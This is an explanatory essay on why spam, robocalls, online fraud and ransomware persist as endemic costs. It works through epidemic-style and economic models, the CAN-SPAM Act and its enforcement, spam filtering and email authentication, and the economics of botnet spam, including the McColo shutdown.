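# How Societies Came to Accept Spam, Ransomware and Cybercrime as Endemic Costs

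## What it means for an online harm to become endemic

An online harm is endemic when it persists at a roughly steady level because new cases arise about as fast as old ones end. Email spam is the oldest familiar example. Robocalls (automated phone calls), payment fraud and ransomware came later. Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's data and demands payment, though the word now also covers extortion that uses only stolen data. People at first treated each of these harms as a problem to end, but firms, insurers and ordinary users now mostly manage them as a running cost.

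Americans reported $20.877 billion in losses to the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) in 2025, in just over a million complaints, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). *Spam and phishing in 2025*, which uses the security company Kaspersky's own data, reports that spam made up 44.99% of the world's email that year. US phones received about 4.35 billion robocalls in July 2026, or roughly thirteen per resident, according to ConsumerAffairs (2026). Only the FBI's figures are official. YouMail, a call-protection company, estimates the robocall total by extrapolating from calls to its own users, and about half of that total consists of payment reminders and notifications, many of them presumably welcome.

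Spam and robocalls are steady enough to be called endemic. Spam's share of email was 48.63% in Kaspersky's *Spam and phishing in 2022*, 45.60% in *Spam and phishing in 2023* and 47.27% in *Spam and phishing in 2024*, a range of less than four points. US robocalls have stayed between about 50 and 55 billion a year for five years, according to Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing*. Online fraud is endemic in the sense that it never goes away, but reported losses are still rising. They were $4.2 billion in 2020 and have grown fivefold since. More diligent reporting can't explain most of that growth, because complaints rose by only about a quarter over the same years.

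Cybercrime does not feel like an emergency in daily life, but in US law it has been one since April 1, 2015, when President Obama declared a national emergency over malicious cyber activity from abroad. President Trump renewed it for another year in March 2026, in *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026), a notice in the Federal Register. The emergency is now in its twelfth year and hard to distinguish from ordinary policy. Its main practical use is to let the government freeze the assets of foreign hackers.

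Officials have not announced that they are giving up, either. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US phone networks, described illegal robocalls as its top consumer-protection priority in *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Robocall Scorecard* (2026). In March 2026 President Trump ordered an action plan against scam centers, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists sanctions and visa restrictions among the penalties for countries that tolerate the centers. Official statements are therefore a poor guide to whether a society has come to live with these harms, and the evidence will be in what people do and spend.

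### The steady state

The word "endemic" comes from epidemiology. A disease is endemic in a place when it is always present at about its usual level. An epidemic is a rise above that level, and elimination means that new cases in the place have stopped. An endemic disease can still be deadly. Malaria is endemic in much of Africa and kills hundreds of thousands of people a year.

The simplest model of a steady level describes an infection that people can catch again after recovering. Let x be the share of the population affected at a given moment. Let b be the spread rate, the number of new cases that one case causes per week when almost everyone else is unaffected. Let g be the removal rate, the share of existing cases that end each week. Only unaffected people can become new cases, so new cases arrive at the rate b × x × (1 − x), while old ones end at the rate g × x. The level stops moving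 when the two are equal, which happens at

x = 1 − g/b

as long as b is greater than g. If g is equal to b or greater, the infection dies out.

Suppose malicious software is spreading through a network of 1,000 office computers. Early on, each infected machine infects another every five weeks, so b is 0.20. Technicians clean 15% of the infected machines each week, so g is 0.15. The infected share settles at 1 − 0.15/0.20, or 25%, which is 250 machines. In an average week, technicians then clean 37.5 machines and another 37.5 become infected, so the total stays around 250.

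If the technicians speed up to 0.18, the infected share falls to 10%, and at 0.19 it falls to 5%. It reaches zero only when g rises to 0.20 and matches b. A smaller increase still lowers the infected share, which may be well worth doing, but the technicians have to keep working at the faster rate. If they slow to 0.15 while a handful of infected machines remain, the number of infected machines climbs back toward 250.

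The same arithmetic shows that the number of removals is a poor measure of the level of harm. The technicians would also clean 37.5 machines a week at a removal rate of 0.05, with 75% of the network infected. This is a reason to be careful with takedown statistics. Kaspersky blocked nineteen million more malicious attachments in 2025 than in 2024, although spam's share of email fell. The arithmetic also shows that an outbreak ends slowly when the removal rate is just above the threshold. At a rate of 0.21, once few machines are infected, their number halves only about every 69 weeks, and a manager who reviewed the program after six months might well cancel it.

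The model also assumes a closed network. If one new infection a week arrives from outside, the number of infected machines stays just under 20 even when the removal rate is 0.25, well above b. A country is in the same position if its police can deal with every offender at home but offenders abroad can still reach its residents.

Fraud doesn't usually pass from victim to victim, so when applying this model to crime, it makes more sense to treat offenders as what spreads. A profitable scam attracts imitators and pays for more callers and better software, while arrests, closed accounts and low earnings drive offenders out. The factor 1 − x then represents crowding, since offenders compete for the same victims. Replacement is easy to find in ransomware, where the FBI identified 63 new variants through complaints in 2025, about five a month. Removal also happens, but on a smaller scale. The FBI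 credits Operation Level Up, its program against cryptocurrency investment scams, with reducing potential losses by more than $500 million since 2024, while Americans reported losing $7.2 billion to those scams in 2025 alone.

The model's weakest assumption is that b and g are fixed. Offenders adapt to the police in a way that computers don't adapt to technicians, so a measure that raises g this year may lose its effect once offenders have worked around it. The model is useful for showing how the level of a problem can hold steady despite efforts to reduce it, then collapse past a threshold, but it shouldn't be used for forecasting.

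### Becker's efficient level of crime

Even where a government could push removal past the threshold, doing so might not be worth the money. The economist Gary Becker gave the standard argument for this in "Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach" (1968), where he asked "how many offenses should be permitted and how many offenders should go unpunished?" In his model, the best policy minimizes the sum of the damage from offenses, the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and the cost of punishing them. Beyond some point, another dollar of enforcement prevents less than a dollar of damage. That point tends to come while some crime remains, because the last few offenses are usually the most expensive to prevent.

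Suppose a type of fraud has 10,000 victims a year who lose $1,000 each, and every $1 million spent on enforcement halves the number of victims. The first million prevents $5 million of losses, the second $2.5 million and the third $1.25 million. The fourth would prevent only $625,000. A government that wants the lowest total cost therefore stops at $3 million, and 1,250 people a year still lose their money.

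This is a good argument against aiming for zero fraud. People often go on to use it to defend whatever level exists, where it is much weaker. The efficient amount of fraud is above zero, but that doesn't show that it is close to $20.9 billion a year.

One reason to doubt that the level of harm is near the efficient one is that the people who decide how much to spend on prevention often don't bear the losses. Economists call a cost that one party's decision imposes on others an externality. In the made-up case, suppose a payment company pays for prevention but bears only a fifth of each loss, $200, while customers bear the rest. The first million spent on prevention now saves the company exactly $1 million, and the second saves it $500,000. The company has no reason to spend more than the first million, so 5,000 people a year are defrauded, four times the efficient level of 1,250.

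The calculation also requires a figure for damage, and the available figures are poor. Reported ransomware losses in 2025 came to only $32.3 million, but the FBI says that number normally leaves out lost business, wages and equipment, and that some victims report no loss at all. The Consumer Federation of America estimates true losses from all online crime at $148.2 billion, more than seven times what victims reported to the FBI, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026).

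Economists also disagree about whether to count the offender's gain. Becker subtracted it from the victim's harm, which makes most of the money a scammer takes a transfer and leaves the effort spent stealing and guarding it as the main social cost. The economist George Stigler objected in 1970 that society has no reason to place a value on what offenders gain. If he is right, as he seems to be about fraud, the damage is larger and the efficient amount of crime is smaller. A single total also doesn't show how the losses are distributed. People aged 60 and over reported $7.7 billion of the 2025 losses, well over a third.

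Becker's theory of deterrence fits online crime less well than his accounting does. He assumed that offenders weigh the chance of conviction and the severity of the sentence, so a state can spend less on police if it raises fines. But if the chance of conviction is close to zero, as it can be for someone running a scam from another continent, raising the fine tenfold adds almost nothing to the expected punishment.

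Becker's conclusion depends on each further reduction costing more than the last, but in the steady-state model this may stop being true near a threshold. Pushing the removal rate slightly above the spread rate eliminates the remaining cases, and much of the spending can then stop. For example, countries no longer had to vaccinate against smallpox once it was gone. Whether eliminating an online harm would bring similar savings depends on how hard the last offenders are to find and how easily new ones can enter. Becker's assumption seems more likely to hold for spam and fraud, because entry is cheap and open to people anywhere in the world.

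### Acceptance, resignation and habituation

A public may put up with a harm because it has decided that ending it isn't worth what it would take, because it has given up, or because it has stopped paying attention. These attitudes look alike from outside, but different things would change them.

Accepting a harm means judging that its cost is worth bearing. A bank accepts some card fraud when it could stop more by declining more purchases but chooses not to because it would lose good customers. It will probably change its mind if the fraud grows.

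Resignation is a belief that nothing can be done. Rising losses only confirm that belief, but a remedy that visibly worked might weaken it.

Habituation means no longer noticing something, as people stop hearing a refrigerator's hum. Researchers have measured it in experiments with repeated security warnings. Even if the harm does more damage or a better remedy appears, a habituated person won't respond until something brings the harm back to mind.

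Only acceptance gives any reason to think that the level of a harm is close to Becker's efficient one, and it matters who accepts the harm, since a bank can accept losses that fall on its customers. Survey figures cited by the White House suggest that many people have not accepted online crime. They show that 73% of American adults have experienced some kind of online scam or attack, and that 87% of older Americans see such attacks as a major problem. People who call online attacks a major problem have noticed them and are unlikely to think them acceptable in exchange for using the internet. Resignation seems the more natural explanation for their inaction, though a survey question about scams makes people think about scams when they might not otherwise.

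### Four routes of absorption

Absorption means that a society stops trying to end a harm and arranges to live with it. Suppression, the alternative, means making the harm rare by acting on offenders, their income or their means. The four main routes to absorption are filtering, pricing, insurance and habit.

Filtering keeps the harm away from its target while the offense itself continues. Nearly half of all email is spam, and most people see little of it. Pricing spreads losses over everyone who uses a service, as when the cost of card fraud ends up in the fees that shops pay and then in what shoppers pay. Insurance does something similar for losses that are rare and large, replacing a possible ransomware bill with a premium that a company can budget for. Habit is a change in people's own conduct, such as letting calls from unknown numbers ring. (It is different from habituation. Someone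 who never answers an unknown number may notice every call.)

All four protections reduce the intended victim's losses in each case. This weakens the demand for anyone to raise the removal rate, and so can help the harm last. Filtering may also slow the spread a little, because an offender whose messages don't arrive earns less, but where sending costs almost nothing, the offender can send more.

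The habits people adopt to avoid scams also cause harm that seldom appears in loss statistics. Robocalls in July 2026 included 1.56 billion notifications and 630 million payment reminders. A person who has learned to ignore unknown callers avoids scams but sometimes misses a call from the pharmacy.

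## The CAN-SPAM Act: how American law permitted unsolicited email

In 2003, Congress estimated that unsolicited advertising made up over half of all email, up from 7% in 2001 (*Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, 2021). It responded with the Controlling the Assault of Non-Solicited Pornography and Marketing Act, or CAN-SPAM Act, which passed the Senate 97–0 and the House 392–5 and took effect on January 1, 2004. The Act allows companies to email advertising to people who never asked for it, provided they meet certain conditions.

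Congress acted when it did largely because of California. More than 35 states already regulated spam, but a company could comply with nearly all of their laws by identifying itself honestly and removing anyone who asked, according to *Spam Gets Canned Federal Anti-Spam Law to Take Effect January 1* (Archie, 2003). In September 2003 California passed a much stricter "opt-in" law, S.B. 186, under which a company needed a person's consent, or an existing business relationship, before sending any advertising. Recipients could sue both the sender and the advertiser for $1,000 per email and up to $1 million per campaign, according to RCFP's *California bans spam, but law may be challenged* (2003). Marketers lobbied Congress to override the law before it took effect on January 1, 2004, and President Bush signed CAN-SPAM sixteen days before that date. The Act won so much industry support because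 it overrode California's law, according to FindLaw's *Congressional Cure-All For Consumers’ Clogged Inboxes*.

There was a reasonable argument for a single national rule. An email address doesn't show where its owner lives, so a law-abiding company couldn't easily tell which state's law applied. But Congress could have solved that problem just as well by extending California's rule to the whole country.

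### What the Act requires and who can enforce it

A commercial email must have truthful routing information and a subject line that wouldn't mislead a reasonable reader. The sender must identify the message as an advertisement, give a valid postal address and include a way to opt out of further mail that keeps working for at least 30 days. The sender has ten business days to act on an opt-out request. People have to opt out separately with each sender, so 10,000 companies could each legally send one message a year to the same address, and its owner would receive about 27 a day.

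The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, enforces the Act alongside other federal agencies. State attorneys general can sue for up to $250 per message. Internet providers can sue for up to $100 or $25 per violation, depending on the offense, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §7706*. Ordinary recipients can't sue under the Act. The spam laws of 23 states had allowed them to, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Passes Anti-Spam Legislation* (2003) pointed out, and in Illinois a recipient could claim $10 per email.

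This left enforcement to organizations with other priorities. The criminologist Alex Kigerl (2015), in *Spammers should be given prison sentences under the CAN SPAM Act*, argued that the FTC was underfunded and that providers had little profit motive to pursue spammers, because most of the harm fell on recipients. This slightly overstates the case, since some large providers did sue. EarthLink, for example, won a $15.4 million judgment against one group of spammers. But providers could usually protect their customers more cheaply by blocking spam than by suing.

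Some individuals tried to sue as providers, a category that courts had read broadly enough to include "any email provider, and even most website owners", according to the legal reference text *§ 9.05 CAN-SPAM Act*. James Gordon, a Washington State resident, collected spam at his own internet domain and sued the senders. In *Gordon v. Virtumundo* (2009), the federal appeals court for the western states ruled that he had not suffered the kind of harm a real provider suffers, such as strain on its network. The court also threw out his claims under Washington's own spam law because CAN-SPAM overrode them.

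The Act overrides any state law that specifically regulates commercial email, except for rules against falsity and deception. California's opt-in requirement therefore never took effect, as the law firm Dorsey & Whitney told its clients in *New Federal Anti-Spam Law* (2004). The Act allows companies to send unsolicited advertising, but it left email providers as free as before to refuse it.

### The registry and the bounties

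Congress also asked the FTC to plan a national do-not-email registry, hoping to repeat the success of the Do Not Call list for telemarketing. In June 2004 the commissioners voted 5–0 to advise against it. *National Do Not Email Registry* (2004) argued mainly that spammers would use the registry to find people to email.

A telemarketer can dial every possible number in sequence, so a list of working numbers isn't worth much. There are far too many possible email addresses to try them all, so a list of working ones is valuable. The FTC calculated that 300 million addresses on a do-not-email registry would sell for $3 million even at one cent each. Consumers Union, which publishes *Consumer Reports*, said it would tell all 42 million of its subscribers not to sign up if the government gave marketers such a list.

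Keeping the registry secret wouldn't have solved the problem. Suppose a spammer submits a million guessed addresses for the government to check and gets back 990,000 that he may legally use. The missing 10,000 are on the registry, so he now knows they are live. Several companies proposed storing only scrambled versions of the addresses, but anyone who already has an address can scramble it the same way and look for a match. Another proposal was to plant secret addresses in the registry and watch for mail to them, but a spammer who only checked his own list would never come across them.

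These objections are convincing for a registry of individual addresses, but they don't apply to another proposal, under which a provider would have registered its whole domain, such as aol.com, as closed to unsolicited advertising. Domain names are already public, so registering them reveals nothing new. The FTC rejected this version, saying it would have no impact on spam because the agency couldn't identify the people who ignored it. That is probably right about most spam, but the same criticism applies to CAN-SPAM's own opt-out rule.

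"Consumers will be spammed if we do a registry and spammed if we don't," FTC chairman Timothy Muris said, according to Out-Law. The agency wanted email authentication first, a technical check that a message comes from the domain it claims to.

The FTC was also unenthusiastic about paying informants. Amateur investigators could often guess who was behind a spam campaign but couldn't prove it, because they had no power to subpoena records from banks and payment processors. The agency thought rewards would work only for insiders, and would need to be $100,000 to $250,000 each. Even then, it called the benefits unclear, since an insider who came forward might be confessing to a crime.

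### The FTC's verdict in 2005

In December 2005 the FTC told Congress in *Effectiveness and Enforcement of the CAN-SPAM Act* that the Act had been effective. It meant that legitimate marketers were following the rules and that the authorities and providers had a useful new basis for lawsuits, which they had used in more than 50 cases. The evidence on marketers was good. FTC staff tested 100 leading online merchants and found that all offered an opt-out and 89% honored it. But neither the compliance nor the lawsuits show that the law reduced the amount of spam people received.

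To measure how spam had changed since the Act, the FTC relied mostly on figures from companies. MX Logic, an email-filtering firm, found that spam made up 67% of the email it handled in the first eight months of 2005, 9% less than a year before. AOL said that its members had received 75% less spam in 2004 than in 2003. A footnote gave less encouraging figures from another filtering firm, MessageLabs, which put spam at 63% of email when the Act passed and 65% in July 2005. AOL's drop is hard to credit to the Act because it counts only spam that got past AOL's filters.

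The FTC itself gave filters much of the credit. Its staff posted new addresses online to attract spam and found that one free email service blocked 86% of it and another 95%. In announcing the report, the agency also claimed that law enforcement had deterred spammers, but it had no comparable test of that claim.

John Levine, an email expert, replied nine days later in *FTC says CAN SPAM is working. Are they kidding?* (2005). He agreed that airlines and bookstores obeyed the rules, but said they had never been the problem. He thought people were seeing less spam only because filtering had improved, and he called filtering a "tax" on every mail provider. By the FTC's own figures, businesses reportedly spent $300 million on anti-spam products in 2003 and nearly $1 billion in 2004. Levine granted that the FTC's cases had shut down some spammers, and he blamed Congress more than the agency because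 Congress had never told it to go after spam itself.

Data on compliance support Levine. MX Logic checked 10,000 pieces of spam a week during 2004 and found that only 0.54% followed the law in July and 7% in December, according to Internet News' *CAN-SPAM in Effect?*. In 2006 its chief technology officer called the Act "a fairly big disappointment", and the company told InformationWeek for *Can-Spam Law 'Big Disappointment'* that compliance never reached 1% that year.

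Most email users were still annoyed by spam in early 2005, but the share had started to fall. The Pew Internet & American Life Project found that it dropped from 77% in February 2004 to 67% in January 2005. Pew described users as "settling into a level of discomfort with spam that is tolerable to them", which sounds like acceptance. A lawyer quoted in United Press International's *The Web* (2005) thought most users were so numb to spam that they hardly noticed it, which would be habituation.

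### Kigerl's measurements

The most careful early test of the Act was Kigerl's *CAN SPAM Act* (2009). He took 2,071,965 spam emails that had arrived between February 1998 and December 2008 at addresses set up as bait, and counted them by month. He then used an interrupted time series, which estimates the existing pattern and tests whether it shifts at a chosen date, here January 2004.

He found no significant change in the amount of spam (p = 0.69), but this is weaker evidence against the Act than it sounds. His best estimate was a drop of about 12%, but given the standard error, the true change could have been anything from a 55% fall to a 70% rise. Monthly spam counts vary so much that the test could easily have missed even a large effect. It also looked for a sudden shift, and a law that works through prosecutions would take longer than a month to have much effect.

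Compliance didn't improve either. The share of spam with an opt-out fell by about five percentage points and the share with a postal address barely changed, but neither change was statistically significant. The share with accurate subject lines fell significantly, by about nine points from 81%. However, Kigerl's software often disagreed with a human reader about which subject lines were accurate, and the decline had begun in 2002, before the Act. He also found no change in the share of spam from US addresses, though spammers can disguise where they are.

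Kigerl's later study covered 5.5 million messages up to November 2013 and examined enforcement month by month. More trials and convictions were followed by less spam the next month, while fines made no apparent difference. More days of detention were also associated with less spam, but more news reports of spammers being detained were associated with more of it. Kigerl suggested that brief detentions made the punishment look trivial. That could be true, but such explanations are easy to find after the fact, and the study can't rule out that something else drove both enforcement and spam.

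Kigerl argues that fines failed because successful spammers can afford them. Another possibility is that spammers often don't pay. In one early CAN-SPAM case, the FTC won a $230,000 judgment and suspended all but $20,000 because the defendants couldn't pay.

### Whether a stricter law would have stopped spam

A ban on unsolicited advertising would mainly have changed the behavior of law-abiding companies, which sent little of the spam. MX Logic's highest figure for the share of spam that complied with CAN-SPAM was 7%. If spam was 67% of all email and an opt-in law had eliminated all of these compliant messages and nothing else, spam would still have been about 65% of email.

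Other countries chose opt-in. The European Union's 2002 directive on electronic privacy requires prior consent for marketing email to individuals, with an exception for a company's existing customers. Australia's Spam Act 2003 also requires consent, though a business can sometimes infer it. Canada's law, in force since July 2014, allows penalties of up to C$10 million. It would also have let recipients sue from July 2017, but the government suspended that provision shortly beforehand.

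These laws had little visible effect on how much spam people received. The FTC's 2005 report cites studies which found that people in Finland and Canada, like Americans, were receiving less spam. Finland was under the EU's opt-in rule, the United States had an opt-out rule, and Canada had no dedicated spam law. Three countries are a small sample, but better filtering explains the pattern more easily than legislation does.

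The FTC's cases suggest that concealment was often a bigger problem for enforcement than senders being abroad, which is the usual explanation for the weakness of spam laws. The agency had no reliable figures on how many of the worst senders were abroad. One defendant based in the US sent spam through computers around the world, moved the proceeds to Latvia and gave a Swedish contact address, before settling for $485,000. Estimates of the share of spam that came from hijacked computers ranged from 48% to 75%. The FTC still needed records held abroad, but it couldn't force a foreign company to reveal who had registered a website.

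The best argument for California's law is that it didn't depend on finding the sender. Even when a spammer hides, customers have to be able to reach the business he advertises. CAN-SPAM lets the authorities pursue that business, but California would have let millions of recipients sue it, and a plaintiff can ask the court for the subpoenas that the FTC's amateur investigators lacked. At $1,000 per message, 1,000 emails would have been enough to reach the $1 million limit.

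American law had already tried this approach with junk faxes, which California's legislature likened to spam in the *California Business and Professions Code*. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 banned unsolicited fax advertisements and let recipients sue for $500 each, or up to three times that if the violation was willful. Junk faxes continued, and in 2002, nearly a decade after the ban took effect, the Federal Communications Commission proposed a $5.4 million fine against a single company, Fax.com. Faxes are also easier to police than spam, because the sender pays for every call and leaves phone records. California's law would probably have deterred some American merchants from spamming, perhaps enough to reduce spam noticeably. It would have done much less about messages that spread malicious software or stole passwords, which had no merchant to sue and were already becoming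 more common by 2005.

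## Spam filters: how email stayed usable while spam continued

CAN-SPAM left email providers free to refuse any message, and email has stayed usable mostly because they used that freedom. A provider usually starts with quick checks on the sending computer, then does the slower work of examining the text of the remaining messages.

### Blocklists

The engineers Paul Vixie and Dave Rand started the first widely used blocklist in 1997 and ran it through an organization called the Mail Abuse Prevention System (MAPS). The blocklist contained the numerical internet addresses of computers that sent spam or helped spammers. Spamhaus, which Steve Linford founded in London in 1998, now runs the best-known lists.

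When a computer connects to deliver mail, the receiving server looks up its address on the list, which takes a fraction of a second. If the address is there, the server can refuse the message without receiving the text. Clayton (2009), in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, studied a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers and found that blocklists and other quick checks had been discarding between 32% and 56% of its spam before the content filter examined it.

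A listing also hurts the company that hosts the spammer, because other customers on the same addresses have their mail bounced too. Hosts had profited from spammers while the operators of other mail servers bore the costs, and blocklists shifted some of those costs back to the hosts. Marketers sometimes sued over their listings. One of them, e360 Insight, won an $11.7 million default judgment in 2006 against Spamhaus, which had stopped defending the case, but an appeals court cut the award to $3 in 2011.

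Spammers responded by sending through other people's computers. They infected home and office machines with malicious software and controlled them remotely in networks called botnets. Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) observed one of the largest, Storm, in *Spamalytics*. Of the roughly 40,000 hijacked computers that reported back on their deliveries, 81% appeared on a major blocklist at some point, most of them before the researchers saw them receive instructions to send spam. Half of those listed later were added within about an hour and a half. The blocklist was fast, but Storm could keep infecting new machines, and many of the mail systems it targeted seemed to have no effective protection.

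### A Bayesian filter at work

A blocklist can't catch the first messages from a newly infected computer, so providers also examine the text. Early filters relied on hand-written rules, such as rejecting anything that mentioned Viagra. "A Plan for Spam", a 2002 essay by the programmer Paul Graham, popularized filters that learn from mail the user has already sorted. These filters apply Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence.

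Suppose a filter has learned from 1,000 spam messages and 1,000 good ones. The word "discount" appeared in 200 of the spam messages and 40 of the good ones, so it is five times as common in spam. "Prescription" appeared in 100 and 10, so it is ten times as common. A new message contains both words. The filter starts by treating spam and good mail as equally likely, which means odds of 1 to 1, and multiplies by the ratio for each word:

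1 × 5 × 10 = 50

The odds are now 50 to 1 that the message is spam, a probability of 50/51, or about 98%.

Whether to block it depends on how bad it would be to lose a good message. If the user thinks that losing one is as bad as seeing 99 pieces of spam, the filter should block a message only when the odds that it is spam exceed 99 to 1, so this one goes through. Suppose "Thursday" is ten times as common in good mail as in spam. A pharmacy's note that a prescription will be ready on Thursday then has odds of 10 × 1/10, or 1 to 1, and is delivered. Spammers began to exploit this by padding their messages with ordinary prose. Adding "Thursday" to the discount advertisement, for example, cuts its odds from 50 to 1 to 5 to 1.

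Words don't turn up independently of each other within spam or within good mail, although multiplying the ratios assumes they do. "Discount" and "prescription" tend to appear together in pharmacy spam, so the filter partly counts the same evidence twice and its probability estimates are too extreme. This matters less than one might expect, because the filter only has to put each message on the correct side of the threshold.

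Large providers now use much bigger models and learn from millions of users who click "report spam". They already filtered spam well in 2008, when Kanich and colleagues arranged for the Storm botnet to send its pharmacy spam to test accounts. Fewer than 7 in 100,000 messages reached a Gmail inbox, fewer than 2 in 100,000 reached a Yahoo inbox, and none reached a Hotmail inbox. The test covered one campaign over a few weeks, so it doesn't show which service was best.

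### Sender authentication and the 2024 rules

The basic email protocol lets a sender put any address in the "From" line. The FTC had wanted this fixed before considering a do-not-email registry. Over roughly the next decade, engineers developed three standards to fix it.

Sender Policy Framework (SPF) lets the owner of a domain publish a list of the computers allowed to send its mail, and the receiving server checks the connecting computer against that list. This check often fails when someone forwards a message, because the forwarding computer isn't on the list. With DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the sending server adds a digital signature created with a secret key, and the receiving server checks it with a public key that the domain's owner has published. The signature remains valid after forwarding as long as the signed parts of the message don't change.

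A scammer could pass both checks for his own domain and still show the reader a bank's address, because SPF checks a return address that most people never see and a DKIM signature can come from any domain. Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance (DMARC) closes this gap by requiring at least one of the checks to succeed for the domain in the visible "From" line. The domain's owner can ask receivers to reject messages that fail, put them in the spam folder, or do nothing.

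Authentication identifies the domain responsible for a message but does not show that the message is honest. A scammer can register a domain that looks like a bank's and set up all three standards correctly. Authentication does make reputation more reliable, because a provider can judge a domain on its past mail without worrying that someone else forged it.

For years many companies didn't authenticate their email. In February 2024 Google and Yahoo made authentication a condition of delivery for bulk senders, which Google defines as those sending about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. These senders must use SPF, DKIM and DMARC, although they may choose the DMARC setting that asks receivers to take no action on mail that fails the check. Their marketing mail must have a one-click unsubscribe option that takes effect within two days, and they must keep the share of recipients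 who report their mail as spam below 0.3%.

These rules are stricter than CAN-SPAM, which allows ten business days for an opt-out and sets no limit on complaints. An advertiser can obey the law and still lose access to Gmail if three in a thousand recipients complain. The rules partly do what California's consent requirement would have done had Congress not overridden it, but two companies wrote them and can enforce them without a court finding a violation.

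Google began enforcing its rules in February 2024 by delaying some noncompliant mail, started rejecting a portion of it that April, and stepped up both measures in November 2025. Microsoft introduced similar authentication requirements for its consumer email service in May 2025. Google reported a 65% fall in unauthenticated messages to Gmail users in 2024, which shows that senders responded, but spam's share of world email in Kaspersky's data rose slightly that year and fell back in 2025. Because that share can also rise when legitimate mail falls, it isn't a clean test of whether the rules reduced spam. Still, the rules appear to have improved legitimate bulk mail more than they reduced the amount of spam sent.

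### What spammers earn and what everyone else pays

Kanich and colleagues took over a small part of Storm to find out why anyone kept sending spam that almost nobody saw. Storm's hijacked computers received their instructions through intermediate machines called proxies. The researchers ran eight proxies and altered the instructions that passed through them, so that links in the spam led to a harmless copy of the advertised online pharmacy. The copy collected no card details. The researchers counted a sale whenever a visitor reached the purchase page, which probably overstates the number of people who would have paid.

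Over 26 days in March and April 2008, Storm sent 347,590,389 pharmacy messages through these proxies. Mail servers accepted about 82.7 million of them, 10,522 people visited the site, and 28 reached the purchase page, or one for every 12.4 million messages sent. Their orders would have brought in $2,731.88.

The researchers estimated that they had seen about 1.5% of Storm's network, so the whole campaign may have earned around $7,000 a day. If it had run continuously for a year, sales would have come to about $3.5 million, and the pharmacy would probably have kept half. These estimates are rough because they rest on only 28 sales, and the researchers warned strongly against applying their conversion rate elsewhere.

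Spam senders reportedly charged a little under $80 per million messages. At that price, this part of the campaign would have cost over $25,000, nearly ten times its sales. The researchers concluded that Storm's operators were probably advertising for themselves and paying only for the upkeep of their software. The researchers found this encouraging because a business with such thin margins might not survive much more pressure.

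Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. The ratio is about 100 to 1, and would be higher if it included costs outside the United States. In the working-paper version, Reiley and Rao (2012) put the ratio for car theft at about a third of that. Spam is therefore an extreme example of an externality.

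These figures strongly support suppressing spam on Becker's own terms, since almost nobody would miss the spammers' income. But the cost would not fall in proportion to the amount of spam, because providers need filters and staff as long as a substantial amount remains. Halving spam would therefore save much less than $10 billion, and most of the savings would come only if spam became rare enough for providers to cut back on both.

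### Why better filters can mean more spam

Reshef and Solan (2005), in *The Effect of Filters on Spam Mail*, built a model in which improving filters can increase the total number of spam messages sent. People with the better filters receive less spam, but people who keep their old ones may receive more. Raising the cost of sending, by contrast, always reduces the total in the model.

For example, suppose an advertisement that reaches someone is worth ten cents to a spammer, each message costs one cent to send, and further copies are worth nothing once one has arrived. With a weak filter that lets through 90% of spam, the first copy earns nine cents on average. A second copy is useful only if the first was blocked, so it earns an average of 0.9 cents. That is less than it costs to send, so the spammer sends only one copy.

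Suppose the filter improves and lets through only 20%. The first copy now earns 2 cents on average, the second 1.6, the third 1.28 and the fourth 1.02. A fifth would earn 0.82 cents, less than the one cent it costs to send, so the spammer sends four. Someone with the new filter receives 0.8 messages on average, slightly fewer than the earlier 0.9, while someone with no filter receives four instead of one. If the filter improves further and lets through less than 10%, even the first copy loses money and the spammer quits. Doubling the cost of sending to two cents while the filter still let through 20% would also have removed the spammer's profit, since the first copy would only break even and the second would lose money.

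In practice, the filters of large providers passed that kind of threshold long ago, but hijacked computers made sending so cheap that the threshold rose. Spammers could also make money from people whose providers filtered badly. They responded to filters by varying the wording of each message and sending more messages, and by 2008 the estimated total had passed 120 billion a day.

### The McColo shutdown

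McColo, a hosting company in California, housed many of the computers that controlled botnets. Complaints about McColo had achieved little. On November 11, 2008, the two companies that connected McColo to the internet cut it off after the *Washington Post* showed them its findings. Six major botnets lost contact with their controllers, and Google (2009) measured a 70% drop in spam.

Spam volume was back at its old level by the second half of March 2009, according to Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009). It had grown by an average of 1.2% a day that quarter, faster than at any time since early 2008. *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (2009) found the same recovery in data from another security company. In terms of the steady-state model, the shutdown removed many cases at once but had no lasting effect on how fast new ones arose or old ones ended, so the level returned.

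Four months with much less spam was still a good result for a decision by two companies, and frequent shutdowns might have kept the level down. But spammers learned to rely less on any one host. Spam recovered in less than a month after other companies cut off a host called 3FN in 2009, and in two days after the shutdown of another, Real Host, according to Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010).

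Clayton also found that, after the shutdown, spam caught by blocklists at the British provider fell by a larger percentage than total spam. McColo's botnets had been sending much of the spam that was easiest to recognize, so a provider that relied on blocklists alone saw a smaller improvement than one would expect from the headlines.

### Three banks

Spammers can easily replace hosts and domain names, but a bank that will process card payments for counterfeit pills is much harder to find. The *Spamalytics* researchers, now part of a larger team, bought products from sites advertised in spam and recorded which banks received the money. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) reported that three banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia and St. Kitts and Nevis, handled payments for the sites behind 95% of the product spam in the study. That figure measures the volume of spam,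 not the banks' share of sales.

This made card processing a chokepoint, a service that most offenders need and few firms provide. A spammer could buy a new domain name for under a dollar, but a new merchant account took days or weeks to arrange. The team suggested that American banks refuse card payments to the few foreign banks involved, much as they already refused some online gambling payments. Virus Bulletin doubted that closing the three banks would end spam, since spammers had recovered from major setbacks before.

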